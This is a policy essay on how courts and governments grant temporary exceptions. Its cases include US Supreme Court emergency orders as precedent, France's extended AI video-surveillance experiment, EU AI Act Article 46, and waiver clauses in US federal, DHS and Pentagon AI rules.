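Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Kavanaugh, accused District Judge William Young of not following a precedent. In their view, the reasoning in an interim order binds lower courts even if the order leaves the final outcome open. They held that even a prediction that one side will probably win should guide judges in similar cases, because people with equivalent claims deserve the same treatment. Gorsuch said the Court had had to step in for this reason three times in a matter of weeks. Young later apologized from the bench and said he hadn't realized that such orders were precedents.

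Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson replied that half a paragraph of reasoning, written without full briefing or argument, was now enough to support canceling hundreds of millions of dollars in research funding. She called the result a "cautionary tale about lawmaking on the emergency docket." She also quoted "conclusive as to the merits" from *Boyle* and took comfort that the new order was not the last word.

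Gorsuch's argument is strongest when an order gives a reason and the next case raises the same question. If judges could ignore the order then, applicants with the same claim would win or lose depending on which judge they drew, and the losing side would keep returning to the Supreme Court. But somebody has to decide which cases are alike, a difficulty Schauer raised about the whole principle. Chief Justice John Roberts and three other justices thought the NIH case differed from the April one because the judge had also set aside general directives. Gorsuch was accusing the judge of disobedience for drawing a distinction that four members of his own Court accepted, although for somewhat different reasons from the judge's.

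The problem is worse when an order gives no reasons. Lower courts then have to guess why the justices acted before they can tell whether a new case is similar, the law professor Stephen Vladeck points out in *169. Emergency Orders as Precedents*. In May 2025, the Supreme Court let the government end temporary protection from deportation for Venezuelans without explaining why. Judge Edward Chen ruled against the government again in September and noted the lack of explanation, according to SCOTUSblog. The Court paused that ruling too in October. The Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court again allows Trump administration to end TPS for Venezuelans* reports that the Court found the legal arguments and relative harms generally unchanged, so "the same result that we reached in May" was appropriate.

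### From interim order to final ruling in 2026

Lower courts continued to block the end of protection for people from other countries, including Syria and Haiti. Bloomberg Government's *Pressure Grows on Supreme Court Over Trump 'Emergency' Wins* described similar resistance in disputes over firings, funding cuts and deportations. The Supreme Court eventually heard argument in the protection cases and explained its reasoning in full in *Mullin v. Doe*, decided on June 25, 2026. It held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing decisions to end protection except, perhaps, on constitutional grounds. This gave lower courts a reasoned holding to apply to every country, whereas the two Venezuelan orders had given them little more than results.

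In a part of the opinion that only four justices joined, Justice Samuel Alito described a ruling on interim relief as "only a predictive—not a final—decision" about a case. Alito was explaining why a court may consider the merits of a request for interim relief before it is sure that it has jurisdiction, so the passage doesn't withdraw what the Court wrote in *Boyle*. But it does show why the *Boyle* rule is awkward, since lower courts must give weight to a prediction that the justices are free to abandon.

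The forecast about Trump's power to dismiss officials was accurate. When the Federal Trade Commission's Rebecca Slaughter challenged her dismissal, the appeals court in Washington declined to extend *Wilcox* to her case and instead followed *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision about the same commission that the Supreme Court had never overruled. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the justices then paused the order protecting Slaughter, took up her case and, on June 29, 2026, overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by 6–3. On the same day they upheld the protection of Federal Reserve governors, whom the *Wilcox* order had already treated as a separate case.

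The appeals court had been wrong about the outcome, but it had followed the rule that lower courts must apply a Supreme Court decision until the justices overrule it. The final ruling doesn't prove that the interim order was well reasoned, since largely the same justices made both. It does show that an interim order can predict the final ruling correctly, although the Alabama case shows that such predictions can also be wrong.

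An interim order had an even more direct effect in a dispute over Texas's congressional map. A lower court had found that the map was probably a racial gerrymander, and in December 2025 the justices let Texas use it while the state appealed. In April 2026 they decided the appeal in a single paragraph, reversing the lower court "for the reasons set forth" in the December order. Vladeck, a prominent critic of the Court's emergency rulings, writes in *223. The Revealing Summary Reversal in LULAC* that the December order had two paragraphs of analysis, one of which dealt only with whether to pause the lower court's ruling. He doesn't think the justices considered themselves bound by that order, and they apparently saw nothing to add to it.

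### What keeps a label in force

Later judges decide how much a non-precedent label matters, and some have more power over it than others. The justices could give their interim orders more authority because they can reverse any lower court that disagrees, and a district judge who had relied on the old understanding could not hold them to it. Appeals judges share an interest in keeping the label on unpublished opinions, since every judge in the circuit would have more work without it. That may be why the routine label has survived, while courts have found it easier to disregard the label in *Bush v. Gore*.

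Even when people accept that an unpublished opinion is not a precedent, a lawyer can copy a good argument from it into a brief without claiming that it binds anyone, and a judge can adopt the argument because it is convincing. A court can make this harder by explaining less, as the appeals courts do to save time. But as the interim orders show, if someone later decides that such a ruling counts as a precedent, people will have to follow the result without knowing the reason for it.

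## Temporary authorization in Europe: French video surveillance and the EU AI Act

In 2023 France allowed AI software to analyze live footage from public cameras at large events, as an experiment that ended as scheduled on March 31, 2025. Parliament has since revived it, extended it to the end of 2030 and opened it to places where no event is going on. Article 46 of the EU's AI Act also lets a national authority temporarily allow a high-risk AI system into use before its safety assessment is complete. Neither law uses a non-precedent label like those of the American courts, so both depend on their time limits.

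### What the French software could do

Some French towns and transport operators were already using such software without a clear legal basis. In July 2022 the data protection authority, the CNIL, argued that automatic detection of suspicious behavior changed the nature of street surveillance and that Parliament needed to legislate. Parliament did so in Article 10 of the law of May 19, 2023 on the Paris Olympics. The article covered sporting, recreational and cultural events with a particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people, along with the surrounding streets and public transport.

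A decree that August listed eight things the software could look for, including abandoned objects, weapons, fires and dangerously dense crowds. The law banned facial recognition, any other biometric identification and automatic links to other databases of personal information. The software could only alert a person in a control room, and nobody could be prosecuted on the basis of an alert alone.

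Each use needed approval from a prefect, the national government's representative in a local area. The prefect had to give reasons in writing and specify the event, the area covered and how long the approval would last. Opponents could ask a judge to suspend the approval. Each approval lasted at most one month, renewable while the original conditions still held, and the whole program had its own time limit.

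### The Constitutional Council's conditions

Opposition deputies challenged the law before the Constitutional Council (Conseil constitutionnel), which can review French laws before they take effect. They objected that an experiment meant for the Games would run for months after the Games ended. The Council's *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023) rejected this objection because the experiment was not limited to the Games and Parliament had set a precise end date. The French constitution allows experimental laws if their purpose and duration are limited.

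The Council tightened the limit on individual approvals. Under the law, a prefect "may" suspend or end an approval when the reasons for it no longer hold, but the Council accepted this wording only on the understanding that the prefect must in that case end the approval immediately.

The Council added that if Parliament later wanted to make the system permanent, it would have to take account of the evaluation and weigh the system's effectiveness against the intrusion on privacy. The Council could then examine the system's constitutionality again. But the requirement to weigh these factors applied to a permanent law, and Parliament has so far kept calling the system an experiment.

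### Results by type of event

According to the Sénat's *Vidéoprotection algorithmique, sécurité privée* (2025), a review by two senators, the Paris police, the national railway SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes used the software 47 times. They ran it on about 800 cameras at around 30 events, at a total cost of about €0.9 million. The review also summarizes how well the software detected each type of event.

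| Event to detect | Performance |
|---|---|
| Entry into a closed area | Broadly satisfactory |
| Movement in the wrong direction | Broadly satisfactory |
| Excessive crowd density | Broadly satisfactory |
| Sudden crowd movements | Uncertain, with very few alerts |
| Abandoned objects | Uneven |
| Weapons | Uneven; only Cannes tested this |
| Fires | Very unsatisfactory |
| A person on the ground after a fall | Very unsatisfactory |

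Véronique Riotton's report for the National Assembly's law committee, *Document faisant état de l'avancement des travaux* (2025), gives similar results but counts crowd movements among the successes. The senators' caution seems more justified, given how few alerts there were. Riotton also reports that 62 percent of the SNCF's alerts for abandoned objects were false. The software flagged car headlights, illuminated signs and fountains at sunrise as fires.

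Alerts led to only eight interventions on the ground, seven by the SNCF and one by the Paris police. The senators point out that interventions are an incomplete measure, because an alert can also help an operator rule out a problem. But an operator who has to dismiss many false alerts may take longer to notice a real one, and the number of interventions doesn't measure that delay either.

The official evaluation committee included 13 independent members, four of them members of Parliament, and 10 representatives of the services using the software and other interested bodies. It judged the software's operational value "limited but real" and found that the experiment respected civil liberties, but criticized the information given to the public as too discreet. The Paris police once published an approval five days after the software went into use, so people could hardly have challenged it during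 that time.

### Why the senators wanted more testing

The senators concluded that the results were too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it. They argued for another trial because of the conditions of the first. The Games had lasted 29 days and most other events only two or three, which left little time to adjust the software to each camera. Users had tested only two companies' products and could not choose which one they got. The interior ministry had ruled out drones and software that learns as it operates. During the Games, so many police officers were on the streets that the software had little to add.

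These are good reasons to distrust the results, whether favorable or unfavorable. A longer test in a quieter place might show that the software helps when few officers are present. The senators therefore suggested deploying it outside major events, in clearly defined areas with serious security risks, for example to detect intruders in the most sensitive parts of a transport operator's premises. They thought monitoring the inside of vehicles would go too far.

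They also praised the experiment because the government had run it as a real test, which they called rare, and not simply as the first stage of a permanent system. All the services that had used the software wanted to keep it or at least continue testing it. The services' experience is useful evidence, but they would also benefit from a new tool that mostly reduces other people's privacy.

Given the inconclusive results, Parliament could have let the experiment end instead of extending it, and asked its supporters to come back with a better design. No one had said beforehand how accurate the software needed to be, so a poor result could always count as a reason for another test. The ambulance director avoided this problem by writing down in advance what would justify renewal.

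### The extension that failed in 2025

Parliament tried to extend the experiment to March 1, 2027, through an amendment to a law on transport security. The Constitutional Council struck down the extension on April 24, 2025, more than three weeks after the experiment had ended. In France, an amendment must have at least an indirect link to the bill it changes. La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital-rights group that opposes the software, cited the ruling in a later submission to the Council as an example of an amendment that lacked this link.

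Riotton stresses that the Council objected to the procedure and did not judge whether the extension was constitutional. As with Section 702 in the United States, the power lapsed for a reason unrelated to its merits, but French users had no existing approvals under which they could keep running the software.

After the authorization lapsed, its supporters only needed a more suitable bill to revive it. They found one in the law on the 2030 Winter Olympics, which France will host in the Alps.

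### From 2027 to 2030

The Winter Games bill extended the experiment to December 31, 2027, and required a new evaluation by the end of September 2027. The Senate added a guarantee of the evaluation committee's independence and let more municipal employees see the alerts. In December 2025, *Amendement n° CL7* (Allemand, Saulignac and colleagues, 2025) proposed deleting the extension, but the National Assembly's law committee rejected it. Parliament later adopted the 2027 date.

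The date was odd because the Winter Games would not start until February 2030. Riotton thought the drafters had probably chosen it to satisfy the constitution's requirement that experiments be limited in time, and agreed with that reason. But the gap made the experiment look unrelated to the Games that supposedly justified it. Riotton wanted the software tested in the Alps before the Games, for example at the 2027 world cycling championships, so that organizers could use what they learned.

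RIPOST, a wide-ranging public-order bill that the Senate passed at first reading on May 26, 2026, included an extension of the 2027 limit to 2030. In the National Assembly's law committee, Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues argued in *Amendement n° CL318* that the evaluations had shown the software to be ineffective, and this time the committee deleted the extension.

The government restored it with the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 907* (2026), which the full chamber adopted in July. Amirshahi, Arrighi and colleagues, from the Green group, tried to keep the end date at 2027 because no evaluation had convincingly shown that the software worked. The Socialists Fégné, Garot and colleagues proposed the same change, but both attempts failed. A joint committee of the two chambers agreed on a text on July 20, and Parliament adopted it the next day.

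On August 14 the Constitutional Council upheld most of the law. La Gazette France's *Sécurité du quotidien* lists the provisions the Council struck down, and the camera experiment isn't among them. The extension is now Article 50 of the law, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026).

### What Parliament finally adopted

The final text, published by the Sénat, allows the experiment to continue until December 31, 2030. As in 2023, the permitted purposes are preventing terrorism and serious harm to people. But the software may now analyze footage from events that are not sporting, recreational or cultural, and the government gave an international summit as an example. It may also analyze footage from buildings and other places open to the public that face a particular risk, either permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. The interior minister sets the list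 of these places.

The time limits on individual approvals have changed too:

- for an event, one month, renewable while the conditions still hold;
- for a place at risk because of exceptional circumstances, as long as those circumstances are likely to last, up to three months at a time, also renewable;
- for a place at permanent risk, as long as the permit for the cameras themselves;
- for cameras on drones and other aircraft, as long as the permission to fly them for surveillance.

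The change to the third limit is the biggest. French camera permits normally run for five years, so a single approval at a large train station could cover the rest of the experiment. The prefect must still suspend an approval when its conditions no longer hold, but a risk that the minister has classified as permanent is unlikely to go away. At these places, the software's opponents, rather than its users, now have to go back to the prefect.

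Başhoruz (2026), in *France : le Conseil constitutionnel valide l’essentiel du projet de loi RIPOST*, reports that the transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, named airports, the Gare du Nord in Paris and the main station in Marseille as the places he had in mind. Millions of people use these places on ordinary days.

In its explanation of the amendment, the government presented the wider scope as the senators' recommendation and said that more varied and frequent use would produce a better evaluation. The senators did recommend a wider scope, but for strictly proportionate uses in clearly defined areas. The adopted text lets the minister draw up the list and doesn't limit which of the eight events the software may detect at each place. The government gave a tourist site as an example.

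The government also cited no new results. The law appears to move the deadline for the next evaluation from September 2027 to September 2030. If the committee delivers its report on time, Parliament will have three months to read it and decide before the new end date. The previous report reached Parliament about a month late.

### The critics' case

Renaissance Numérique (2023), a French think tank on digital policy, called the program a "pseudo-experiment" a month before the law took effect. La Quadrature du Net describes a "strategy of small steps," in which supporters introduce the software for an exceptional event and then extend it repeatedly, so the public never gets to debate whether to have it at all. The group argues that approvals for Taylor Swift concerts show how loosely officials interpret the risk of terrorism or serious harm. In an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale,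 opposition deputies similarly objected that a tool presented as exceptional for the Olympics is becoming a lasting one. The amendment would have banned the software at political and trade-union demonstrations, but the adopted article has no such ban.

In February 2026 the Assemblée nationale passed, at first reading, the *Proposition de loi visant à encadrer l’utilisation par les commerçants d’outils d’analyse* (2026), which would let shops use similar software against theft. Deputies including Weissberg and Yadan tried to add this to the RIPOST bill as another experiment. In 2023 the Constitutional Council had counted it in the Olympic law's favor that the software could not be used where only property was at risk, as is the case with theft from shops. The joint committee removed the shop experiment from the bill.

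Another bill, filed in the Senate in May 2026, would make the software generally available. It went to the Senate's law committee, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Étapes de lecture* (2026). The bill's introduction, on the Sénat website, refers to the Olympic experiment when explaining the technology. A non-precedent label in the 2023 law could have given opponents an argument against both bills, but it could not have bound Parliament, which is free to change its own laws.

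The critics' prediction about how long the system would last has held up well. Their description of it as a sham fits the later extensions better than the original experiment. The evaluation published in 2025 reported unflattering results, and the software went out of use on schedule that year. By July 2026 the government was asking for three more years and many more places based on the same evidence. The end date forced supporters to win a new vote each time, and they lost one of those votes in committee. But each successful extension also gave them a chance to ask for more, and Parliament agreed to wider access to the alerts in the Winter Games law and to new places and longer approvals in the RIPOST law.

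### Article 46 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including those for hiring, border control and certain kinds of police work. The Act also lists systems that rank emergency calls, so the ambulance service's software would count as high-risk in the EU. The French camera software probably would not, because it doesn't identify people and spotting an abandoned bag isn't a listed use. Before a high-risk system is sold or used, its developer must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets requirements such as those for data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Developers carry out this assessment themselves for most of the listed uses.

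Article 46 lets a country's market surveillance authority, which enforces product rules, allow a specific system into use before the assessment is complete. The authority needs a justified request and exceptional reasons of public security, protection of life and health, environmental protection, or protection of key industrial and infrastructural assets. The permission applies only in that country and for a limited period while the assessment continues, and the developer must finish the assessment "without undue delay."

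If the ambulance service were in the EU, its director would therefore need the authority's approval to use the system. The fire and the long waits on hold would probably qualify as exceptional reasons. Unlike the director, the authority would not have to deal with an empty dispatch room. This arrangement resembles the independent control over waivers that the *Columbia* investigators wanted for NASA.

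The authority must also conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, so Article 46 formally keeps the safety standard and waives only the need to complete the assessment first. It's hard to see how an authority could reach that conclusion with confidence, since the assessment is supposed to provide the evidence. A developer that has finished most of its tests might have enough evidence. The ambulance system's developer, with most tests still to run, probably would not, and a strict authority would refuse the system however long callers were waiting.

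### Urgent use before approval

Police and civil protection authorities may start using a system without permission in an urgent case involving public security, or when there is a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety. They must then request permission during the use or afterwards, without undue delay. For urgent police use of live facial recognition, the Act requires the request within 24 hours.

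If the authority refuses permission, the users must stop immediately and discard all the results and outputs. This removes part of the temptation to use the system before asking, because the police could not keep a list of suspects it produced. But discarding the outputs doesn't undo an arrest or search that has already taken place, and officers will remember what they saw. An ambulance service could use this route only if its country treats it as a civil protection authority.

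### The Commission's power to object

The national authority must tell the European Commission and the other member states about each permission it grants, although it may leave out sensitive details of police operations. If none of them objects within 15 days, the permission counts as justified. If another country objects, or if the Commission thinks the permission breaks EU law or that the authority was wrong about the system's compliance, the Commission must consult the country concerned and hear from the companies involved. It then decides whether the permission is justified, and if it isn't, the national authority must withdraw it.

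Unlike the French experiment or an American national emergency, this gives the decision to someone outside the country that wanted the exception. The weakness is that silence counts as acceptance, and fifteen days is a short time to examine a technical system that another country's authority has already judged compliant, particularly if the police have withheld the operational details. Article 46 also doesn't provide for a second review if the assessment takes a long time.

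The Act requires the authorization to last for a limited period but sets no maximum. It is sensible for the authorization to expire when the assessment ends, because it exists only to cover the time until then. But a developer whose system is already in use has less reason to hurry, and "without undue delay" can be interpreted in many ways. An authority can add a fixed end date, and a cautious one would.

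Authorities have had little reason to waive the assessment under Article 46 so far, because developers don't have to complete it until the requirements for high-risk systems apply. Those requirements were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, or a year later for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The 2026 amendments to the Act postponed these dates to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the amendments did not change the wording of Article 46.

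### The older exception for medical devices

The EU has more experience with a similar exception for medical devices. A 1993 directive let national authorities allow individual devices that had not gone through the normal assessment, if this helped protect health. The current version is Article 59 of the Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017. It also covers AI in medical devices, because Article 46 of the AI Act does not apply to AI in products that have their own rules on exceptions.

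Article 59 is looser than Article 46 in several ways. A national authority may allow a device in the interest of public health or of patients' health or safety, without finding that the device meets the legal requirements. The article doesn't limit how long a national permission lasts or require an assessment to be under way. The authority must tell the Commission and other countries about the permission unless it is for a single patient, but there is no 15-day period for objections. In exceptional cases, the Commission can extend one country's permission to the whole EU, but only temporarily.

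The exception was used on a large scale during the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020, when hospitals were short of masks and other equipment, the Commission recommended that national authorities let products onto the market before their assessments were complete, as long as they were adequately safe. Governments could also buy products without the CE mark, the usual sign of compliance with EU rules. Those products could go only to health workers, only during the crisis, and could not enter normal distribution. The restrictions on who could receive the products probably helped as much as the time limit, because they kept manufacturers from building an ordinary market that they would lose when the crisis ended.

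In April 2020 the EU also postponed most of the new Medical Device Regulation by a year, to May 2021, so that authorities and manufacturers could concentrate on the pandemic. But it brought the regulation's exception, Article 59, into force immediately, a year before most of the ordinary requirements applied.

After a crisis, uncertified masks are easier to withdraw than an uncertified AI system. A hospital can use up its stock and order certified masks, but an ambulance service may have come to depend on its system.

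## Waivers from the US government's own AI rules

American agencies mostly grant exceptions to themselves, whereas the European Commission can overrule a European authority that lets an AI system into use under Article 46 before its assessment is complete. Three sets of rules on the US government's own use of AI let an official waive safeguards: a 2025 White House memorandum that covers most federal agencies, a 2026 directive at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. These rules bind only the government, unlike the restrictions it placed on private companies' models in 2026. None of the three appears to set a final end date for waivers. Agencies hardly used waivers in the first year of the White House memorandum, and two agencies instead decided that some of their systems no longer needed the safeguards.

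### High-impact AI

On April 3, 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. Much of the memorandum is about adopting AI faster, but it also requires safeguards for high-impact AI. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights, safety, critical infrastructure, or strategic assets such as classified information.

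OMB lists 15 kinds of use that it presumes are high-impact, including emergency services, medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects and decisions about government benefits. The ambulance service's ranking system would probably be on that list if a federal agency ran it. Having a dispatcher confirm the rankings would not by itself take it off the list, because a system can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

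An agency must test a high-impact system before deployment and assess its likely effects in writing. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, train its operators and make sure humans can intervene. It must also give affected people a way to appeal, where appropriate, and let users and the public comment. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to put these practices in place and had to stop using any high-impact system that still did not comply.

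### A waiver with a yearly check

Every agency has a chief AI officer, who can waive one or more of the practices for a specific system. The officer must first find in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system in its particular setting, that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations." The ambulance director could have argued that finishing the test would increase the risk to safety, since callers would have continued to be put on hold for another four months.

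The officer may not delegate the decision. Within 30 days of granting or revoking a waiver, the officer must send OMB its scope, justification and supporting evidence. The agency must also publish a summary of each waiver, as far as law and government-wide policy allow, or state publicly that it has none. If the conditions in which the agency uses the system change significantly, the officer must reassess the waiver. A vendor replacing the model should therefore lead to a reassessment, which a time limit alone would not require.

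A waiver that meets these requirements would contain much of the ambulance service's nine-part record, including the rule set aside, the reason, the scope and the approver. It would not need an expiry date, a renewal test or a non-precedent label.

The chief AI officer certifies each year that a waiver is still valid, but the memorandum sets no expiry date and no limit on the number of certifications. It also doesn't provide that a waiver lapses if the officer misses a certification, whereas a national emergency ends if the president doesn't renew it. The council of chief AI officers that OMB created in the same memorandum does have an expiry date. It shuts down after five years unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

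The same officer grants and certifies the waiver, and that officer's duties include promoting AI across the agency. Lawrence Mulloy had a similar conflict over the shuttle boosters, but his superiors said they had never heard of his waivers, while OMB and the public should hear of the AI waivers within weeks or months. The memorandum requires a report to OMB but not OMB's consent.

The memorandum does not address precedent for waivers, though for ordinary approvals OMB tells agencies to "streamline approvals" where possible for closely related uses with similar risks. The system-specific finding for a waiver probably has some of the effect of a non-precedent label, because a second applicant can point to the first waiver but the officer still has to assess the second system on its own facts.

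### What agencies did at the deadline

*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, an article from the government technology news site FedScoop, covers the April 2026 deadline. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies, and at least five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither replied nor published an updated inventory of their AI systems.

Most agencies' inventories did not mention waivers, and a few listed them as an option that nobody had used. The one waiver FedScoop describes, at the Department of Energy, excuses Los Alamos National Laboratory from having an independent review of a tool that searches documents for lessons from earlier work. The department classifies the tool as not high-impact, so it's hard to see why it needed a waiver.

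Waivers might be rare because agencies followed the rules, and some apparently did. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required information for 90 deployed high-impact systems, including some that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. The Department of Labor told FedScoop that it had paused or discontinued any system that didn't meet the requirements.

Other agencies had not met all the requirements and had no waiver. NASA's inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review of its only high-impact system and that the monitoring procedures were still in progress, although a spokesperson said the system had proper safeguards. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact system had not met all the requirements either. Under the memorandum, an agency whose system falls short must finish the work, obtain a waiver or stop using the system.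 A missing waiver may therefore mean that an agency needed no exception, or that it made one without recording it.

### Reclassification in practice

Two agencies reclassified high-impact systems as not high-impact, which exempted them from the safeguards. The Department of Energy had listed two deployed systems at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as high-impact, Microsoft's office assistant Copilot for Microsoft 365 and the related Copilot Studio. Its April inventory listed both as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency made the same change for an AI system that manages records. Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact systems or moved them back to a stage before deployment, which also exempted them.

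Some of these changes were probably correct. People mostly use an office assistant to draft and summarize text, which is rarely the principal basis for a decision about someone's rights or safety, so it may have been a mistake to classify it as high-impact. But the classification depends on use, and the same assistant would be high-impact if a laboratory used it to screen job applicants. Because the changes came at the deadline, it is reasonable to ask for an explanation. The Department of Energy did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment.

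Reclassification is much less work than a waiver. If a use is in one of the 15 listed categories, "an appropriate agency official" has to notify the chief AI officer in writing that the system doesn't meet the definition of high-impact. This official can be fairly junior, and nobody has to certify the decision again each year. A waiver needs the chief AI officer's own decision and a risk assessment, and it amounts to a public admission that the agency is running a high-impact system without one of the safeguards. Most managers would presumably prefer reclassification.

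Three reclassified systems at two agencies are too few to show that the waiver procedure caused the agencies to remove them from the high-impact category. There are also some checks on reclassification, since the chief AI officer can reverse a classification at any time and agencies must publish a summary of each determination and each waiver. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that waivers could become more common and would then indicate how well agencies are managing risk. Counting reclassifications alongside waivers would make them a better indicator, since an agency with no waivers might have reclassified its systems instead.

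### The pilot exemption

An agency can also call a deployment a pilot. OMB exempts pilots from the minimum practices on four conditions:

- the pilot is limited in scale and duration;
- the chief AI officer has certified it, and the agency keeps a central record of the certification;
- people who may interact with the system can choose whether to take part, when possible;
- the agency applies the minimum practices where practicable.

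An exemption of this kind makes sense because an agency can't learn how a system performs in real conditions without using it. But the memorandum doesn't require the agency to measure anything, or even to decide what it wants to measure. It sets no maximum length or number of users, and the ban on delegation applies only to waivers. The ambulance director could have described the 90-day deployment as a pilot under these terms, even though it covered every call that reached the remaining room and callers having a heart attack could hardly have opted out.

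A pilot certificate is therefore the easiest way to postpone the safeguards for a new system, and its only time limit is the phrase "limited duration". France, by contrast, gave its camera experiment a fixed end date and an evaluation committee, but Parliament still extended it after disappointing results.

### Homeland Security's power to waive its own bans

DHS, which handles border control and immigration enforcement, revised its AI policy, Directive 139-08, in September 2026. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the department's chief AI officer may now waive any requirement in the directive, "including prohibited uses of AI at DHS." One prohibition bars staff from relying on AI output alone to arrest or search someone, impose a civil penalty or deny government benefits. Another, quoted in FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, bars improper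 large-scale surveillance and improper predictions of people's emotional state or future behavior.

To grant a waiver, the officer has to coordinate with relevant officials, consider the circumstances and document the technical and operational reasons. The waiver must also be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy.

Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that the chief AI officer can lift a ban without setting an expiry date, notifying Congress or the public, or getting an independent review from the department's privacy or civil rights offices. He told FedScoop that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center doubts that the legal limits will help much, because any competent chief AI officer could write a justification that explains away a conflict with other policies.

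The legal limits restrict the waiver power in two ways. First, OMB's memorandum is government-wide policy, so DHS must still apply the safeguards for high-impact AI unless the officer follows OMB's own waiver procedure, which requires yearly certification and a public summary. Second, some of the department's bans only repeat the law, so no waiver could lift them. For example, an earlier version of the directive, excerpted in CDO Magazine, bans any use of AI that applicable laws already prohibit.

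The critics' objection is more serious for the bans that DHS added itself. OMB's memorandum has no list of forbidden uses, so it doesn't require an officer who lifts one of these bans to tell OMB or the public. The directive also covers the department's intelligence staff and its national security systems. OMB's safeguards don't apply to either, so the only record of a waiver there might be a file inside the department.

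A department can reasonably want the power to waive its own bans, since nobody can foresee every emergency. But an emergency justifies a short waiver, and DHS could have limited each one to 30 or 90 days and still acted quickly. Officials may not even need a waiver from the surveillance ban, because it covers only "improper" monitoring, and they can conclude that it doesn't apply to a program they consider proper.

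In September, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), a DHS agency, awarded Thomson Reuters Special Services a $125 million contract for services that would let ICE monitor a million people and identify possible criminal behavior before it happens. In the only official reply in FedScoop's article, an ICE spokesperson said the agency would check any use of AI under the contract against the directive. That doesn't answer the critics, because the directive includes the waiver clause.

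### Skipping the senior review of autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. Both groups include the Pentagon's head of policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Among other things, they verify that commanders can exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force, that the weapon stays within the intended time and area, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

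The waiver clause, a single sentence, lets any of four senior officials ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review "in cases of urgent military need." The directive doesn't define urgency, and the clause has no time limit, renewal procedure or requirement to notify anyone. The same four officials would otherwise conduct the reviews, so an official who thinks there is no time for a review can ask to skip it but can't decide alone.

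A waiver removes only the senior review. The directive's separate requirements for realistic testing and a legal review of the weapon still apply, as does the law of war. The clause is narrower than the one at DHS, which allows any requirement in that department's directive to be waived.

The directive also addresses precedent more fully than the other rules do. One approval can cover later versions of the same weapon. A new version needs its own review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that it falls outside what the officials approved. These criteria specify what makes two cases alike, as Schauer asked.

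As the directive is worded, waiving the senior review of a weapon does not count as approving the weapon. If a weapon has not been through the review, a modified version of it must be reviewed unless an exemption applies. If the deputy secretary waived the review for a weapon during a war, its makers could not use that waiver to avoid review of an improved version afterwards. The directive contains no non-precedent label, but the effect on later versions is similar.

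Four kinds of weapons are exempt from the senior review. They include operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship or vehicle against incoming missiles or other objects. Here, too, officials can avoid a waiver by deciding that a weapon is exempt, but the rules for doing so are stricter than OMB's. Defense Department guidance must require staff to document the decision before development and again before fielding. Commanders must get approval through the senior review before they use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside the exemption.

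### Telling Congress how long a waiver will last

Congress has added some of the disclosure that the directive lacks. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, as recorded in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, requires the secretary of defense to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any waiver. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state the waiver's "anticipated duration." It must be unclassified, though the secretary can attach a classified annex.

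The anticipated duration is only a forecast. The Pentagon could expect a waiver to last six months and keep it for three years without violating Section 1061 or having to send the committees a second notice. But the Pentagon must write down a period at the start, which gives the committees a date to ask about.

In *The NDAA*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) propose closing this gap by requiring the Pentagon to update the committees whenever it extends a waiver beyond its forecast period, and regularly if a waiver has no stated end. Congress already requires an annual report on lethal autonomous weapons through 2029, including any that received a waiver. But the analysis warns that the report might omit waivers from earlier years, so a waiver could run for years after the first notice without Congress hearing of it again.

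The proposal would leave the deputy secretary's power unchanged, since a waiver would continue even if the Pentagon failed to send Congress the update. Its advantage is that it would interfere very little with military operations during a war. An expiry date could force a commander to withdraw a weapon in the middle of a battle because an official had missed a deadline, whereas a late update would not. The updates would restrain anyone only if the committees read them and objected.

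People outside the government cannot easily tell how often the Pentagon has used the waiver. The department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons have gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

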